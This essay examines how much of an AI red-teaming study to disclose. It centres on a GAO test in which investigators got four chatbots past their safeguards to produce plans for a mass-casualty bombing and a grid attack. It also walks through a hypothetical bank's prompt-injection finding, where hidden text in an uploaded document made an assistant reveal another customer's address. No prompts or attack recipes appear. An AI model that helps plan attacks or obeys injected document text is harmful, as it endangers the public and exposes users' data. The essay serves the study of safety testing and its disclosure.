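In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, had to decide what to publish and what to withhold when it released *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI. The report describes tests of the four most-used chatbots (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini). Investigators tried to get two of them to plan a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two to plan an attack on the electrical grid.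 All four produced a plan in under 12 hours. All four also resisted at some point, by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators got past the safeguards with common techniques.

Alder (2026) writes in *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* that the developers did not know about the tests and that each chatbot was tested only once. GAO's Kevin Walsh said experts had confirmed that the suggested explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect.

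| What GAO published | What GAO held back |
|---|---|
| The names of the four chatbots | Which chatbot produced which plan. The results table calls them Platforms A to D |
| The two scenarios | The prompts |
| That common techniques got past the safeguards | How the investigators used them |
| The kind of target and method in each plan | The "recipes" for carrying out the attacks |
| A redacted timeline, an altered image and a simulated map | The originals |
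| Letters from all four companies | |

GAO probably published slightly more than it needed to. It gave enough detail for *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (Gettys, 2026) to describe the preparations in one of the plans, which most readers didn't need to understand the danger. Labeling the chatbots A to D may not hide their identities well either. One chatbot produced a simulated video, so if only some of the four could make videos at the time, readers can narrow down which it was.

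### What different readers can learn from it

A lay reader of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* learns that four leading chatbots, all with safeguards, gave a determined user dangerous help. The online summary adds that the information wasn't new, but the chatbots assembled it into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. This warning is clear and useful, although it doesn't show which chatbot is safest or how often any of them would fail.

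Developers can learn from the order of events. One chatbot's owner locked GAO's account only after the chatbot had given out the information, as Gettys reports, so whatever detected the misuse acted too late. Another chatbot erased parts of a conversation, possibly by mistake. But developers need the prompts and transcripts to repair a specific failure. GAO interviewed officials from all four companies and discussed more than 300 prompts with one of them. Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that Anthropic nevertheless said it could not verify the findings. This suggests Anthropic received less than a system's owner would under the Canadian guidance.

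The discussion of the 300 prompts also shows how a success rate can mislead. Alder reports that, by that company's account, about a third of the responses were harmless answers, a third refusals and a third redirections to something less harmful. Walsh said the testers still got what they were after. Three harmful answers in 300 would not show up in these rounded figures, and a chatbot that had just helped to plan a bombing could have a success rate of 1 per cent per prompt.

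A sceptic can check several choices in the design. GAO picked the chatbots by usage statistics and assigned each to a scenario at random, so it did not pair a product with the scenario most likely to embarrass its maker. Its investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. According to Mascaro, they also reported mistakes, noting that roads were in the wrong place in one case and that walls would obstruct the view in another.

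A sceptic will find gaps in GAO's evidence. GAO worked with experts to decide which parts of the plans they could safely check, so calling a plan "viable" partly depends on judgement. One test per chatbot is enough to prove that each could fail, but not to rank them, especially as two had a different task from the others. GAO itself cautions that the "under 12 hours" could vary with the topic and the user's experience, and experienced investigators may well have been faster than a typical criminal.

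### How the companies replied

All four companies said their products had improved since the tests. Google pointed out that GAO had used earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledged that work remained. These statements may be true, but only a retest with the withheld prompts could show whether the attacks would now fail. GAO or another trusted body would have to run the retest or supply the prompts.

Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, and told GAO that it designs its safeguards assuming any one of them can fail. It also disputed the comparison between models. That objection seems fair because GAO tested each model only once and used two different scenarios, though readers can compare little from GAO's anonymized table.

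SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, noted that GAO had used a paid US account. Gettys reports that the company said such accounts have a "lower risk profile" and different moderation rules. GAO's result may therefore not apply to free accounts, but this isn't very reassuring, because terrorists can also buy subscriptions.

The companies' best objection is that the test had no control group. GAO did not have other investigators attempt the same plans with only a search engine, so nobody measured how much time or skill the chatbots saved. GAO's contrast between hours and "weeks or months" is plausible, but it would take an uplift study, which makes that comparison, to support it. The objection doesn't affect GAO's more basic finding that the safeguards failed to stop answers they were supposed to stop.

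### The case for publishing more

The main scientific reason to publish more is to allow replication, because other researchers can catch a tester's mistakes only if they can see what happened in the test. Nobody outside GAO can repeat its test from the public report. A missing detail can change a conclusion, as one did for the virology score in OpenAI's report on o3.

More detail would also let readers compare chatbots. A company choosing one for its staff would like to know which of the four resisted longest. Naming the chatbots in GAO's case would have added little, because a single test can't support a ranking. Names would matter much more if testers gave every chatbot the same tasks many times. Withholding them then would hide useful evidence from customers and protect the weakest product from criticism.

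Publicity can push companies and governments to act. Mascaro reports that Hassan, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January, plans to hold one of her first hearings on AI risks and wants to block the release of models without adequate safeguards. GAO got this response without publishing any prompts. But results that don't name the platforms put pressure on the industry as a whole, and each company can hope that the worst platform in the table belongs to another company.

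It is harder to show that publicity leads to repairs. The four companies strengthened their safeguards between the tests and the release of the report, but they were probably doing that anyway.

### The case for holding more back

Published details can help attackers directly. GAO's investigators used common techniques, so some of what it withheld is probably already public. Even so, a tested combination of prompts would save an attacker hours of trial and error, and could work on products GAO never tested. Learning that common techniques work on all four chatbots might also encourage someone to try them. GAO could have avoided that only by withholding the finding, which the public had a strong claim to know.

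A report can also cause more alarm than its evidence justifies. In a statement quoted by Alder, Senator Hassan said a terrorist can log on to an AI platform and leave with a "concrete playbook" in less than 12 hours. The statement omits the safeguards GAO had to get past and its caveat about the user's experience. This is a reason for careful wording more than for secrecy, because if GAO had published less about its method, readers would have had even less information to check the statement against.

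Companies might also test less if every failure they find makes the news. GAO's test can't show whether this happens, because the companies neither ordered it nor knew about it. Companies do have an incentive to test less when testing is voluntary, just as they have an incentive to report fewer incidents. A company could make openness less damaging by publishing each failure together with its repair, by a set deadline. Outside tests also help, because a company can't avoid their bad results by doing less testing itself.

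The case for publishing is strongest for a test's design, counts and limits and the status of fixes, and the case for withholding is strongest for working prompts and harmful answers, which mostly appear in separate parts of the report. Details such as the name of a vulnerable product that its owner has not yet fixed are harder to decide on, because customers and attackers both want to know them.

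### Letting an independent body check the withheld part

An independent body can read the withheld material and publish a statement on whether the public version is fair, so readers don't have to see everything themselves or simply trust the organisation that wrote the report. METR already does something similar when it discloses whether a company's redactions affected its conclusions.

The statement has to be specific, because "we reviewed the evidence and were satisfied" could describe a month's work or a ten-minute conversation. For the bank, it might read:

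> We read the full findings, the 48 conversations that the bank's automatic judge flagged, and the retest results. The bank's public summary describes them fairly. The bank has withheld its test files, system instructions and the full conversations. We found nothing in them that would change a customer's view of the risk. We did not repeat the attacks or read the 552 conversations that the judge did not flag. The bank paid us a fixed fee, agreed before we started, and could not edit this statement.

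The sentence about the 552 conversations matters because readers might otherwise assume that the reviewers had looked for missed successes. The contract should let the reviewers publish a statement that the summary is misleading if they disagree with it. Otherwise, the bank could drop their statement and find a more agreeable reviewer.

The reviewers can also repeat part of the test. In GAO's case, a second body could run the withheld prompts several times against the current versions of the four chatbots and publish only how many prompts still produced a plan. That would address Google's point about older models without revealing the prompts. The second body could also tell each company privately which attacks still worked. ISED sees a similar role for impartial third parties in holding private test items and running them on new models.

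All this depends on the body being independent, which a government agency isn't automatically. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence is an independent division of the US Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that a White House office had recently asked the center's officials to report to it informally. A company might hesitate to give such a body its most sensitive results, and the public might wonder whether politics had affected the statement, though the request doesn't show that anyone changed a finding. The statement should therefore also disclose whom the reviewers report to and who else can see the material.

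A statement from reviewers doesn't help readers who distrust them, and reviewers can miss things. When most of the evidence is withheld, as in METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic, a statement can only partly make up for it.

### Writing the public summary

The public summary should cover what the testers tried, what went wrong, what has changed and what is still unknown. Customers should be able to easily find anything they can act on. In the draft below, the bank assumes that the changed look-up tool passes its retest, the launch goes ahead, and the summary appears on 20 January 2027, the date it gave the developer for describing the weakness.

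> **How we tested our customer-service assistant**
>
> In October 2026, we paid three testers to spend 120 hours trying to make the assistant misbehave. They used a copy of our systems with invented customers, so nobody's real data was at risk. They tried to cause 60 unwanted results, ten times each, and caused 9 of them at least once. We chose the 60 because they worried us most. The tests show what can go wrong, but not how often it will happen to you. The most serious problem was that hidden text in an uploaded document could make the assistant show one customer's address to another. We delayed the launch and changed the system so that the assistant can only look up the customer who is logged in. When the testers tried again, they could not get another customer's address. Hidden text might still affect the assistant in other ways, so we don't let the assistant open a dispute while it is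 reading a document. One tester advised us to switch off document uploads for three months, and we explain below why we decided against it. The assistant can still write insulting text if somebody asks for it. We plan to fix this by 31 January. We tested only in English, and we did not test with a screen reader. We have kept our test files private because they could help someone attack other companies. An independent reviewer has read our full findings and comments on this summary below. We ask you to call us at once if the assistant shows you information about someone else.

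The page leaves out the model's exact version, the severity scores and the judge's error rates because customers can't use them. It mentions that one tester disagreed, because the managers' choice affects customers directly. The page can link to a longer public version with the counts and intervals.

Before publishing the page, the bank should show it to a few people who weren't involved in the test and ask how likely the assistant is to reveal their address. If someone answers "15 per cent", because 9 of the 60 attacks worked, the sentence about how often things go wrong needs to be clearer.

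A press officer with less space might replace the page with one of these sentences:

| Misleading sentence | What is wrong with it | Accurate replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "The assistant passed red teaming." | The test had no overall pass mark, and one result broke a rule that blocks the launch | "Testers caused 9 of the 60 unwanted results they tried for. One of them exposed a customer's address, so we delayed the launch to fix it." |
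| "The assistant is 8% unsafe." | The 8 per cent is the share of attempts that an automatic judge flagged, including its mistakes. It says nothing about ordinary conversations | "People confirmed that 31 of 600 deliberate attacks worked (5.2%). This does not estimate how often ordinary conversations go wrong." |
| "No transfers were possible." | The testers failed in 100 attempts, which doesn't prove that nobody could succeed | "None of 100 attempts to send money to a stranger worked. That cannot rule out a rarer attack, but our payment system separately blocks refunds to any account except the one that paid." |

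The replacements are longer because each includes its caveat. GAO put its caveat about the 12 hours in the same sentence as the figure, after a semicolon, but the senator's statement left it out. The bank can't prevent such an omission either, but a newspaper that quotes any of these replacements in full will report that result accurately.
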